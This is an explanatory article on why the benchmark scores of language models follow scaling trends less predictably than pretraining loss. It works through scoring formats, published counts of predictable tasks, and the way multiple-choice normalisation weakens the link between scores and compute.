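# Why task performance is harder to predict than loss when language models are scaled up

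## What is being predicted, and how are tasks scored?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train the model on a very large body of text. Larger models trained on more text predict text better, and the improvement is regular enough that developers can draw its curve in advance. Downstream tasks are what people test a model on after this training, such as answering science questions or writing a working program. Scores on these tasks follow such curves much less often.

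### Loss

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns only to predict the next token. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does so on text from outside the training data. For a text of T tokens, x_1 to x_T, the loss is

L = −(1/T) × [log P(x_1) + log P(x_2 | x_1) + … + log P(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1})]

Each P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, given everything before it. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

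Suppose a text begins "She opened the" and continues "window and looked". A model gives "window" a probability of 0.125, then "and" 0.25, then "looked" 0.5. These figures are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below. The loss on these three tokens is the average of the negative natural logarithms of their probabilities. Those are 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69, so the loss is 1.39. If a larger model raises the probability of "window" to 0.25 and leaves the other two unchanged, the loss drops to 1.16.

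Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. In the example it is 4, the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) caution in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that such figures are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text avoids this problem, because the number of bytes is the same for every model.

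### Compute, scaling laws and extrapolation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave the usual estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) requires about six operations per training token, two to compute the prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. A model with N parameters and D training tokens therefore needs about C = 6ND operations. By this estimate, Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, needed roughly 6 × 10^23 operations. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

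A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or a task score, to model size, amount of data or training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows power laws, in which multiplying one of these quantities by a fixed factor shrinks the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, as long as the model had enough data. The gain per doubling is small, but some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

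Extrapolation means using such a law to predict a model larger than any that went into the fit. In outline:

1. Train a series of small models with the same recipe, varying their size and the amount of data.
2. Measure the loss or the task score of each one.
3. Fit a curve to the results.
4. Read off the curve's value at the compute of the larger model.
5. Train the larger model and compare.

The last step shows whether the curve predicts anything, but it takes the most compute. A check that takes less is to hold back the biggest runs from an existing collection. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, did this with the runs behind Chinchilla. The original loss formula described the whole collection well when they fitted it to all of the runs, but it was less accurate when they fitted it only to low-compute runs and tested it on runs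 with 50 times more compute.

Researchers can also use a scaling law to choose a model's design. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla paper, predicted that the compute used to train an earlier model, Gopher, would have produced a better model if it had been used to train one a quarter of the size on four times as many tokens. The researchers then trained that smaller model, and it outperformed Gopher.

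The best-known forecast of a single large model's loss is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run. GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training set, was very close to the prediction.

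### Base models and post-trained models

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If it is given a question on its own, it may continue with another question, as in a list of exam questions. Post-training is all later training, such as instruction tuning (further training on requests paired with good responses) and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. The chat assistants people use are post-trained models.

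Loss forecasts concern base models, and so do many of the task forecasts built on them. A short prompt may not make the task clear to a base model, so evaluators often put a few solved examples before the question. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared prompts with no examples and with five, and found that five gave more informative scores. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, though this result covers only one model and one kind of question.

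### Scoring one question four ways

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and the rule matters more than one might expect. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses the sample item "Which option best describes a renewable energy source?", with the options coal, oil, solar and natural gas. Suppose a small base model produces the following numbers.

| | Coal | Oil | Solar | Natural Gas |
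|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the full answer text | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Its logarithm | −3.91 | −4.61 | −3.51 | −5.52 |
| Logarithm per token | −3.91 | −4.61 | −3.51 | −2.76 |
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.20 (A) | 0.15 (B) | 0.35 (C) | 0.25 (D) |

The evaluator can also score **full answer texts**. The prompt contains the question without the options, and the evaluator appends each option in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. "Solar" has the highest total, so the model gets the item right.

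Every extra token lowers the total, so long answers start at a disadvantage. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing the total by the answer's length. Here "Natural Gas" is two tokens, and "Gas" is easy to predict after "Natural", so "Natural Gas" has a higher average per token than "Solar". Under this per-token rule, which Lee and colleagues apply in this format, the same model with the same probabilities gets the item wrong. Biderman and colleagues describe another correction, which subtracts the log-probability that the option has without the question. No correction works for an option such as "none of the above", which makes sense only when the other options are in the prompt. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, acknowledges this limitation.

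**Answer letters.** Now the prompt lists the options labeled A to D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters. The correct letter, C, has the highest probability, so the item counts as correct. People take multiple-choice exams this way, but the format also requires the model to connect the content of an answer with its label.

The two formats can give very different results. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on both, without solved examples. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, average accuracy was 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with full texts. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the likeliest continuation of a short passage, it was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with full texts. Which format suits a model also depends on the model's size, which matters for forecasts.

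In both formats the usual score is accuracy, which awards one point if the correct option ranks highest and none otherwise. Qian and colleagues compare it with two continuous scores. The first is the probability of the correct answer, which is 0.03 for the full text "Solar". The second is the choice-normalised probability, which divides that figure by the summed probability of all the listed options, giving 0.03 / 0.064, or 0.47. The denominator is small because, without the options in the prompt, this model places only 6.4% of its probability on the four answers and the rest on other continuations. Accuracy depends only on which option ranks highest, so if training raised the probability of "Solar" from 0.001 to 0.019 while "Coal" stayed at 0.02, accuracy on the item would remain at zero.

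**Exact match.** The evaluator can instead let the model write an answer and compare it with a reference, here "Solar". In the simplest version, the program takes the most probable token at every step. Suppose that after "Answer:" the most probable token is "The", with a probability of 0.2. The output then begins with "The" and the item scores zero, although the model passed when the evaluator compared the raw probabilities of the option texts. "Solar power" would also fail a strict comparison, as would "Wind", which is a good answer to the question when the options are not shown. Biderman and colleagues use the term Key Problem for the difficulty that the same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising those wordings are the models being tested.

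**Pass rate over repeated attempts.** A model can also produce many answers to the same item, with each token drawn at random according to its probability. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used a score called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They generated n attempts, counted the c correct ones and computed

pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

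where choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. If 6 attempts out of 200 at the sample question read "Solar", pass@1 is 0.03, pass@10 is 0.27 and pass@100 is 0.99.

This method suits tasks where lucky guesses are rare and a machine can check the result. It would be uninformative on a question with four short answer choices, because random guessing would soon find the right one. Chen and colleagues used it in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written programming problems, each with unit tests (small automatic checks that the program does what it should). A single attempt by their 12-billion-parameter model, Codex, passed with probability 0.9 on a problem that asks for 1 to be added to every number in a list, 0.17 on one about summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 on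 one about unscrambling an encoded string. Codex solved 28.8% of the benchmark's problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts each.

### The puzzle

All four scores come from the same next-token probabilities that make up the loss, so one would expect them to change smoothly when the loss does, and sometimes they do. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered forecasts of its HumanEval pass rate from models with at most a thousandth of the compute, and most were close. But the company had set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, because it could not estimate very low pass rates from small models. GPT-4 also did worse than forecast on the easiest group. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task on which scores had fallen as models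 grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Other work finds that this irregularity is common. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes tasks that improve steadily with scale, tasks that level off and tasks that get worse. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found a close fit to a simple trend in only 39% of the cases it examined. A model's loss on general text is also a weak predictor of how it ranks on hard problems. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on six reasoning benchmarks. The correlation between their ranking by loss and their ranking on each benchmark averaged 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The models came from six families and had different post-training, so this is a harder test than following one recipe as it is scaled up.

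Task performance is harder to predict than loss partly because of how the two are defined. Loss averages over every token in a large sample of text, most of which is unrelated to any given test, while the score on a benchmark item depends on a few tokens, and often on which of them the model ranks first. Task performance is also harder to forecast in practice. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that task forecasts face the same tuning difficulties as loss forecasts, and that these are worse because task forecasts involve several training stages and many tests.

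### Who needs the forecasts

Developers need predictions of task performance to choose designs. Before paying for a large run, they must settle on an architecture, training text and a training recipe, usually by comparing small models. But small models often score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, as *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, points out. When every model is guessing, the scores can't show which design is best. The Olmo 3 team therefore looked for substitute measures that already show differences at small scale.

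People who plan for risks also need forecasts. They want to know when a model will be able to do a particular dangerous thing, and they cannot learn this from a ranking of training recipes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge, which makes it hard to prepare for them. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) says that economists and governments also have an interest in forecasts, which bear on decisions about taxation and regulation.

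Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now formally commit to making such forecasts. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, published by the digital-policy project CADE, reports that participants at a meeting of the signatories' taskforce considered combining the companies' estimates into one industry-wide view.

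The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training uses more than 10^25 operations of compute. Compute is easy to calculate in advance, but the risk depends on what the model can do, so how well the threshold identifies risky models depends on how well compute predicts capabilities.

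## How often do task scores follow a predictable curve?

In the best-known count, Lourie and colleagues found that 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%, followed a predictable curve. They worked mostly with small models and judged the curves by eye. Other ways of counting give half of the tasks or more, and close to all if the count excludes tasks on which small models do little better than guessing.

### Early examples of sudden jumps

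*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) uses published results to contrast smooth improvement in loss with erratic improvement in specific abilities. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved three-digit additions less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version solved them 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, but the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. A family of Google models improved very little on a set of programming problems over two orders of magnitude in size, then went from solving 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion.

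Ganguli and colleagues compared a single task to a single day's weather, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

The examples show that jumps happen, but not how often, because Ganguli and colleagues picked them for being abrupt. The curves also had few points. There was no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the addition score may have risen gradually between those sizes.

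*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) made a broader count by manually sorting all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many research groups. It called a task emergent if small models scored at chance and large ones scored well above it. Other tasks were labelled "smoothly increasing", or "flat" if no model beat chance. The companion list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, includes 67 BIG-Bench tasks, about a third of the collection.

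Some researchers hold that jumps in task scores come mostly from the scoring rule, because accuracy and exact match give a model no credit for getting steadily closer to the right answer. Others point to jumps that remain when the score gives partial credit. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in French-to-English translation.

### The 46-task count

Lourie and colleagues reanalysed results that Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) had used in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* to predict average scores across many benchmarks. The data covered 104 models and 46 tasks, including many standard ones such as HellaSwag. For each task, Lourie and colleagues plotted the models' scores against their loss and sorted the plots into six categories. The counts below come from a task-by-task list in Robertson (2025), *Can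 Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, a reply to Lourie and colleagues.

| Category | What the score does as loss falls | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises, with little scatter around the trend | 18 | HellaSwag, MMLU |
| Trendless | Stays flat, or scatters too much to show a trend | 9 | MathQA |
| Noisy | Rises, with a lot of scatter | 7 | BoolQ, LogiQA |
| Non-monotonic | Switches between rising and falling | 6 | CommonsenseQA, ARC-Challenge |
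| Inverse | Falls | 4 | Reading questions from the LSAT and SAT exams |
| Breakthrough | Starts flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | 2 | PubMedQA |

Lourie and colleagues also fitted a curve to each task, using the formula from Gadre and colleagues:

error rate = ε − k × exp(−γL)

Here L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are numbers fitted separately for each task. The error rate is near ε when the loss is high, and it drops faster and faster as the loss falls. The published version of the paper prints R², the share of the variation in scores that the curve accounts for, next to each plot. The researchers assigned categories by eye rather than by R² because they did not want the result to depend on one particular formula.

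Lourie and colleagues judged whether each task was predictable from a curve that already included the largest models, so a task could pass without anyone having forecast its scores. HellaSwag is one of the 18 tasks that passed. But when Gadre and colleagues used smaller models to forecast the HellaSwag error rate of their largest ones, they missed by 26% to 82% of the true value, depending on the training text. If "predictable" means that smaller models can be used to forecast the scores of larger ones, 39% may be too high.

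HellaSwag and MMLU also each appear twice in the list of tasks, with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt, so there are fewer than 46 independent cases. One of the seven noisy tasks, SIQA, had incorrect answer labels in the software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their experiments. Lourie and colleagues write that they left SIQA out of their analyses, but it is on Robertson's list. Without SIQA, the share is 40%.

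### The same task can show different trends

To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their loss on the same sample, called validation data. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of sample can change which training text looks better. They compared models trained on C4, which contains filtered English web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes computer code. When loss was measured on C4, both groups' HellaSwag scores followed the same curve. When loss was measured on text in 100 programming languages, the C4 models did much better on HellaSwag, even at a worse loss. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, RedPajama looked better when the validation data was C4, but C4 looked better when it was code.

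This is probably because RedPajama models were trained on more code. They can reach a given loss on code while they are still fairly weak at English. A C4 model has to be larger or train for longer to reach the same loss, and the extra size or training also improves its performance on English tasks.

This matters most to developers who are choosing between training texts. Those who keep the training and validation text fixed and only make the model larger avoid the problem. *Small-Scale Experiments*, which Lourie wrote with other colleagues in 2026, relies on keeping the text fixed. It cites evidence that models with the same training text and the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tuning. If so, poor tuning cannot explain most of the irregular curves among the 46 tasks, because a badly tuned model would have both a higher loss and a lower score,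 which would put it on the same curve. But developers cannot use this match between loss and score to predict the score at a loss that no model has reached yet.

Details of the experiment can change a trend even when the training text stays the same. Lourie and colleagues compared the results from Gadre and colleagues with those from DataDecide, another public collection of models, on ten tasks that both had used. They measured the loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) on C4, so that both sets of models had the same horizontal axis. Three of the tasks illustrate what they found:

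- CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in the older results and rose cleanly in DataDecide. The older version offered fewer answer choices, but prompts and architectures differed as well, so the comparison can't tell which detail was responsible.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, showed no trend in DataDecide. Lourie and colleagues put this down to the narrow range of losses among those models. The older models covered a wider range, and there a trend did emerge.
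- MMLU rose in both, but with a different shape and a different amount of scatter.

The BoolQ case is a reason to be cautious about the "trendless" label in general, since a plot may be flat only because the models were too similar.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, whose authors include all three from the 46-task count, later measured how well such curves transfer. It fitted an S-shaped curve for each task to DataDecide runs. When applied to other model families, the curves had errors around four times as large as on DataDecide runs that differed only in their random seed.

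### Would a looser test raise the share?

The number of tasks counted as predictable would change a good deal with a different standard for how closely a curve must fit. Robertson, at Stanford, objected in July 2025 that the first version of the paper never gave such a standard. Robertson then gave the 46 plots to o3, an OpenAI model, and asked it to label each one as predictable or not. Robertson used one strict prompt and two that followed the paper's own description of a predictable curve, and ran one of those two twice.

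The table below splits the results by whether small models could do the task at all. Gadre and colleagues had picked out 17 of the 46 tasks because, on each, at least one of their models with 154 million parameters beat chance by ten percentage points or more.

| Who judged | All 46 tasks | The 17 above chance | The other 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues, by eye | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| o3, strict prompt | 3 | 2 | 1 |
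| o3, looser prompt, first run | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| o3, looser prompt, second run | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| o3, another looser prompt | 23 | 15 | 8 |

The strict result is a doubtful lower bound, because two of the three plots that o3 accepted were ones that Lourie and colleagues had called noisy, and it rejected HellaSwag. The looser runs are more useful, although the same prompt produced 24 passes in one run and 30 in another. Across all three looser runs, 22 tasks passed every time, 16 failed every time, and 8 had mixed results. By this looser standard, about half of the tasks clearly pass and about a third clearly fail.

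That reading is too generous in one way. Both breakthrough tasks were accepted in all three runs, presumably because an S-shaped curve looks orderly once all of it is visible. A forecaster who had only the flat part would not have known that scores would rise.

The choice of tasks makes at least as much difference as the choice of judge. Judged by eye, 65% of the above-chance tasks passed, compared with 24% of the other 29. Those 29 include all nine trendless tasks and all four inverse ones. Most of the models were probably close to guessing on these tasks, and some of the downward trends may only be drift around the guessing level. Leaving such tasks out would exclude from the count abilities that small models lack, which are often the ones that matter to people who plan for risks.

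Robertson recommended a numerical rule, such as an R² of at least 0.9, and at least two independent judges. The published version of the paper, from November 2025, defines each category in words and reports R², but sets no cut-off. In it, Lourie and colleagues respond that researchers might disagree about formal criteria too. They might, but a stated cut-off would at least let others repeat the count.

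Some newer work applies simple numerical tests, though for other purposes. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used one to find which of its 22 tasks gave a useful signal at small scale. A task passed if the model trained on the most text beat chance by at least two percentage points, and if accuracy and amount of training had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of at least 0.5. Ignoring ties, that correlation means the model with more training scored higher in at least three out of four pairs. Based on eight checkpoints, 17 of the 22 tasks (77%) passed. The test is lenient, because a curve can pass it and still be too irregular to extrapolate.

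*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports more regular curves. Its models had 14 million to 600 million parameters, and their limited training text was extended by either repeating or paraphrasing it. On each task, the results from all runs lay on a single curve that never changed direction as loss fell. Most of the models behind the 39% figure were about the same size, so small size alone does not make curves irregular.

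### Would larger models raise the share?

Of the 104 models in the reanalysed data, 95 had 411 million parameters or fewer. There were 34 or 35 models for each of the three training texts, and only three in each group had more than a billion parameters. The low-loss end of each curve, which matters most for a forecast, therefore has very few points. Even the largest run used less than 10^22 operations, roughly an eightieth of the number used to train Chinchilla.

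Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple studied larger training runs in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They set out to challenge the view that task scores are too unreliable to predict, citing Lourie and colleagues among others as holding it. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve from training compute to accuracy, using runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations, and then predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions missed by 2.0 percentage points on average. The smallest miss was 0.5 points, on the science questions of SciQ, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems.

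These are accurate forecasts of held-out models, which the 46-task count did not include, but they conflict with the count on only one task. Six of the twelve benchmarks are also among the 46 tasks, and Lourie and colleagues had already labelled five of those six predictable. The sixth is ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions. Its scores were non-monotonic in the older data, but Krajewski and colleagues predicted them to within 0.7 points, so the newer setup or the larger models may well have helped on that benchmark.

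The test also didn't cover the hardest cases. Krajewski and colleagues excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores vary too much, so their method can't be used on a task until some models have started to succeed at it. Their forecasts also covered only a 6.7-fold increase in compute, compared with a thousandfold increase in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 on HumanEval.

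Larger models may also add another kind of irregular curve, in which a task looks flat in small models and then improves sharply in large ones. Only 2 of the 46 tasks were breakthroughs, against about a third of BIG-Bench tasks in the earlier count, which included far larger models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The two lists contain different tasks, but part of the gap probably comes from curves of this kind. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots performance against loss on three BIG-Bench tasks for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and each task has a visible tipping point in the loss. A task that is trendless in small models can therefore improve at larger scale in a way that the small models' results don't predict.

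Training compute predicts task scores less accurately when models are trained in different ways. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that base models trained with more compute often score lower than ones trained with less. This is evidence against inferring a model's abilities from its training compute alone, as legal compute thresholds do, but not against a predictable curve within one developer's series of models.

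### How large are the misses?

Sorting tasks into predictable and unpredictable doesn't show how far off a forecast would be. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports that S-shaped curves that predicted task scores from loss were off by an average of 3.6 percentage points on 66 tasks. The researchers gave each curve the model's true loss at the point they wanted to predict, so none of the error came from forecasting the loss.

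Whether a prediction error is large depends on how much the scores vary. A crude baseline is to ignore the loss and always predict the average accuracy of earlier models on the task. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the curve's error was 1.7 points and the baseline's was 3.5. On HellaSwag, the errors were 4.0 and 6.6 points. Knowing the loss hardly helped on MMLU, where the errors were 3.6 and 3.9, or on BoolQ, where they were 6.5 and 7.0.

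BoolQ scores are also erratic within single training runs. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) reports repeated tests of models during 24 training runs. HellaSwag scores rose at every test in all 24 runs, while neither BoolQ nor CommonsenseQA scores rose at every test in any run. One small dip is enough to fail that standard, but BoolQ scores also rose less often from one test to the next than those of any other task in the suite. This may have affected the paper's comparison of its new architecture with an existing one. The new architecture trailed on BoolQ by 0.25 points at 1.4 billion parameters and by 7.85 points at 8 billion.

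## How does multiple-choice scoring weaken the link with scale?

Most of the benchmarks discussed so far are multiple-choice, and the score on a multiple-choice item depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Pretraining loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that came next, however it spreads the rest over other tokens. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that this difference helps explain why loss follows scale more closely than task scores do.

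### From log-probability to accuracy

The calculation starts with the model's loss on a single item, L, which is the negative log-probability of the correct option given the question. An evaluator then works out:

1. The probability of the correct option, p(correct) = exp(−L).
2. The choice-normalised probability, q(correct) = p(correct) / [p(option 1) + … + p(option n)].
3. Accuracy, which is 1 if q(correct) is higher than q for every other option, and 0 if it isn't.

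Some evaluators replace accuracy with the Brier score, which sums (t_i − q_i)² over all the options, where q_i is the probability the model assigns to option i, and t_i is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The score ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each of these quantities follows training compute. They tested five families of open models on twelve benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande, and kept the result for every item. The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 13 billion. For each of the other three families (OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), the main comparisons used checkpoints saved during the training of a single model with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers also compared checkpoints of the largest Pythia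 model.

They then computed the correlation between compute and score for each item across a series of models or checkpoints. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means every increase in compute came with a better score. Two other kinds of correlation gave consistent results.

On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of items in every model family had a correlation with scale above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. Converting the log-probability to a probability doesn't affect the correlations, because the models stay in the same order. After choice-normalisation, only about 40% of items had a correlation above 0.75. Using the Brier score made little further difference, but using accuracy weakened the correlations again. Most of the other benchmarks and model families showed the same pattern.

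Each item behind the 90% figure is a single question, which suggests that loss is not regular only because it averages over many tokens. On these benchmarks, the log-probability of one correct answer usually rises with compute too. The link with scale weakens mostly at a later step, when the evaluator takes the other options into account.

Part of the final drop, from choice-normalised probability to accuracy, occurs because accuracy on one item can only be 0 or 1, so many models tie. In a series of eight models, an item that only the smallest model gets wrong has a rank correlation with scale of 0.58, even though accuracy never falls as the models get larger. Choice-normalised probability is continuous and avoids these ties, so the fall from 90% to 40% is better evidence that multiple-choice scoring weakens the link with scale.

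A high correlation also shows only that a score goes up, not by how much. Schaeffer and colleagues already had every model's results and did not try to predict those of the larger models from those of the smaller ones. They acknowledge that a useful method would have to identify well in advance when an item will change from wrong to right.

### One question on three models

Suppose three models of increasing size answer "What is the capital of Australia?", with the options Canberra, Sydney, Auckland and Jakarta. The evaluator compares the probabilities each model assigns to the full answer texts. The probabilities used here are invented.

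| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Canberra" (correct) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Probability of "Sydney" | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Probability of "Auckland" | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Probability of "Jakarta" | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Log-probability of "Canberra" | −3.91 | −3.22 | −2.53 |
| Choice-normalised probability of "Canberra" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
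| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of "Canberra" doubles from each model to the next, so its log-probability rises in equal steps. A straight line through the log-probabilities of the small and medium models would therefore predict the large model's exactly. The same method applied to the choice-normalised probability predicts 0.30 for the large model, but the actual value is 0.67. When the models are scored on accuracy, the small model is right, the medium model is wrong and the large model is right.

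All of this comes from the wrong answer, "Sydney". The medium model might have picked up a strong association between Australia and its best-known city before it learned to tell the best-known city from the capital. The model's loss on the correct answer would not reveal this. The Brier score is continuous but also zigzags, so partial credit alone does not make a score predictable.

### Why a forecast needs the wrong options

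Dividing the top and bottom of the choice-normalised probability by p(correct) gives

q(correct) = 1 / [1 + sum over wrong options of p(wrong) / p(correct)]

q and accuracy depend only on the ratios between the options' probabilities. If every option became twice as likely, the loss on the correct answer would improve, but q and accuracy would stay the same. Consistent with this, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues found in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) that getting a model to place more of its probability on the listed options does not reliably make it choose the right one.

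Even q doesn't always determine whether the model answers an item correctly. The answer must be right if q is above 0.5, since no other option can have more, and with four options it must be wrong if q is below 0.25. Between those values, the result depends on how the rest of the probability is divided among the wrong options. The medium model, with a q of 0.40, was wrong because "Sydney" had 0.50, but it would have been right if the three wrong options had shared the remaining 0.60 equally. In real data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that nearly any value of p(correct) could occur with nearly any value of q.

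On several benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability of the wrong options tends to rise along with that of the right one as compute grows. This is probably because a better model is more likely to produce the right kind of answer, such as the name of a city, and the wrong options are usually of that kind too. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the probabilities of the wrong options stay fixed while that of the right one rises. In the example, holding "Sydney" at 0.01 would give the medium model a q of 0.67, when the true value is 0.40.

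The forecaster therefore has to predict the gap between two rising probabilities, and a modest error in either can reverse the result. If a forecast had put "Sydney" at 0.035 for the medium model instead of 0.05, it would have predicted a correct answer. Knowing the typical relation between the probabilities of right and wrong options doesn't help much, because the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude between items with the same probability for the right one.

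Predicting accuracy requires a curve for every option of every item, and together the curves must capture how the options' probabilities change relative to one another. A benchmark of 1,000 items with four options each would require 4,000 curves, each fitted to data from perhaps ten models or checkpoints. Schaeffer and colleagues thought the relation between right and wrong options was strong enough to make this worth trying, but they left it to future work and said it was unclear whether such curves would extrapolate.

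Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, fit far fewer numbers. They borrow a method from the design of school and university exams, which gives each test taker an ability and each question a difficulty. Their formula for question j is

predicted probability of the correct choice = σ(d_j × (θ − z_j))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, θ is the model's ability, z_j is the question's difficulty and d_j sets how steep the curve is. Ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If d_j is 1 and the difficulty is 2, models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 have predicted probabilities of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73.

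Truong and colleagues applied this to 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. After working out the questions' difficulties from existing models, they needed only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate how a new model's scores would scale, about as well as the usual method or better. But the formula has no separate terms for the wrong options, and each question's curve can move in only one direction, so it could not reproduce the fall from 0.50 to 0.40 and the rise to 0.67 in the Canberra example. The method works to the extent that such reversals cancel out over many questions.

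### Does averaging over items help?

People usually want to forecast a benchmark score, which is an average over hundreds or thousands of items, so many reversals on individual items cancel out. Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, a larger model answers 200 correctly that a smaller model got wrong, and misses 150 that the smaller model got right. Accuracy rises by 5 percentage points. If the changes are independent, chance would typically move this figure by about 2 points, so the larger model would nearly always score higher. With 100 items and the same proportions, chance would typically move it by about 6 points, and the larger model would score lower about one time in five.

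This helps to explain why Krajewski and colleagues forecast benchmark accuracy so closely without modelling the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues measured unpredictability in single items, and a benchmark's average need not be as unpredictable.

Predicting accuracy requires scoring each item before averaging. Averaging the probabilities over the whole benchmark first would require only a few curves, but those averages don't determine accuracy. Suppose a benchmark has two items. On the first, the correct option has a probability of 0.08 and the strongest wrong option 0.03. On the second, the correct option has a probability of 0.02 and the strongest wrong option 0.05. The averages are 0.05 for the correct options and 0.04 for the wrong ones, and accuracy is 50%. If both items had probabilities of 0.05 and 0.04, the averages would be the same but accuracy would be 100%.

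Averaging also does not help when the wrong options gain or lose probability on many items at once. A model that tends to choose the best-known name would repeat the Sydney mistake on many geography questions, and adding more questions of the same kind would not cancel it out. The answer letters cause the clearest example of such a shared error.

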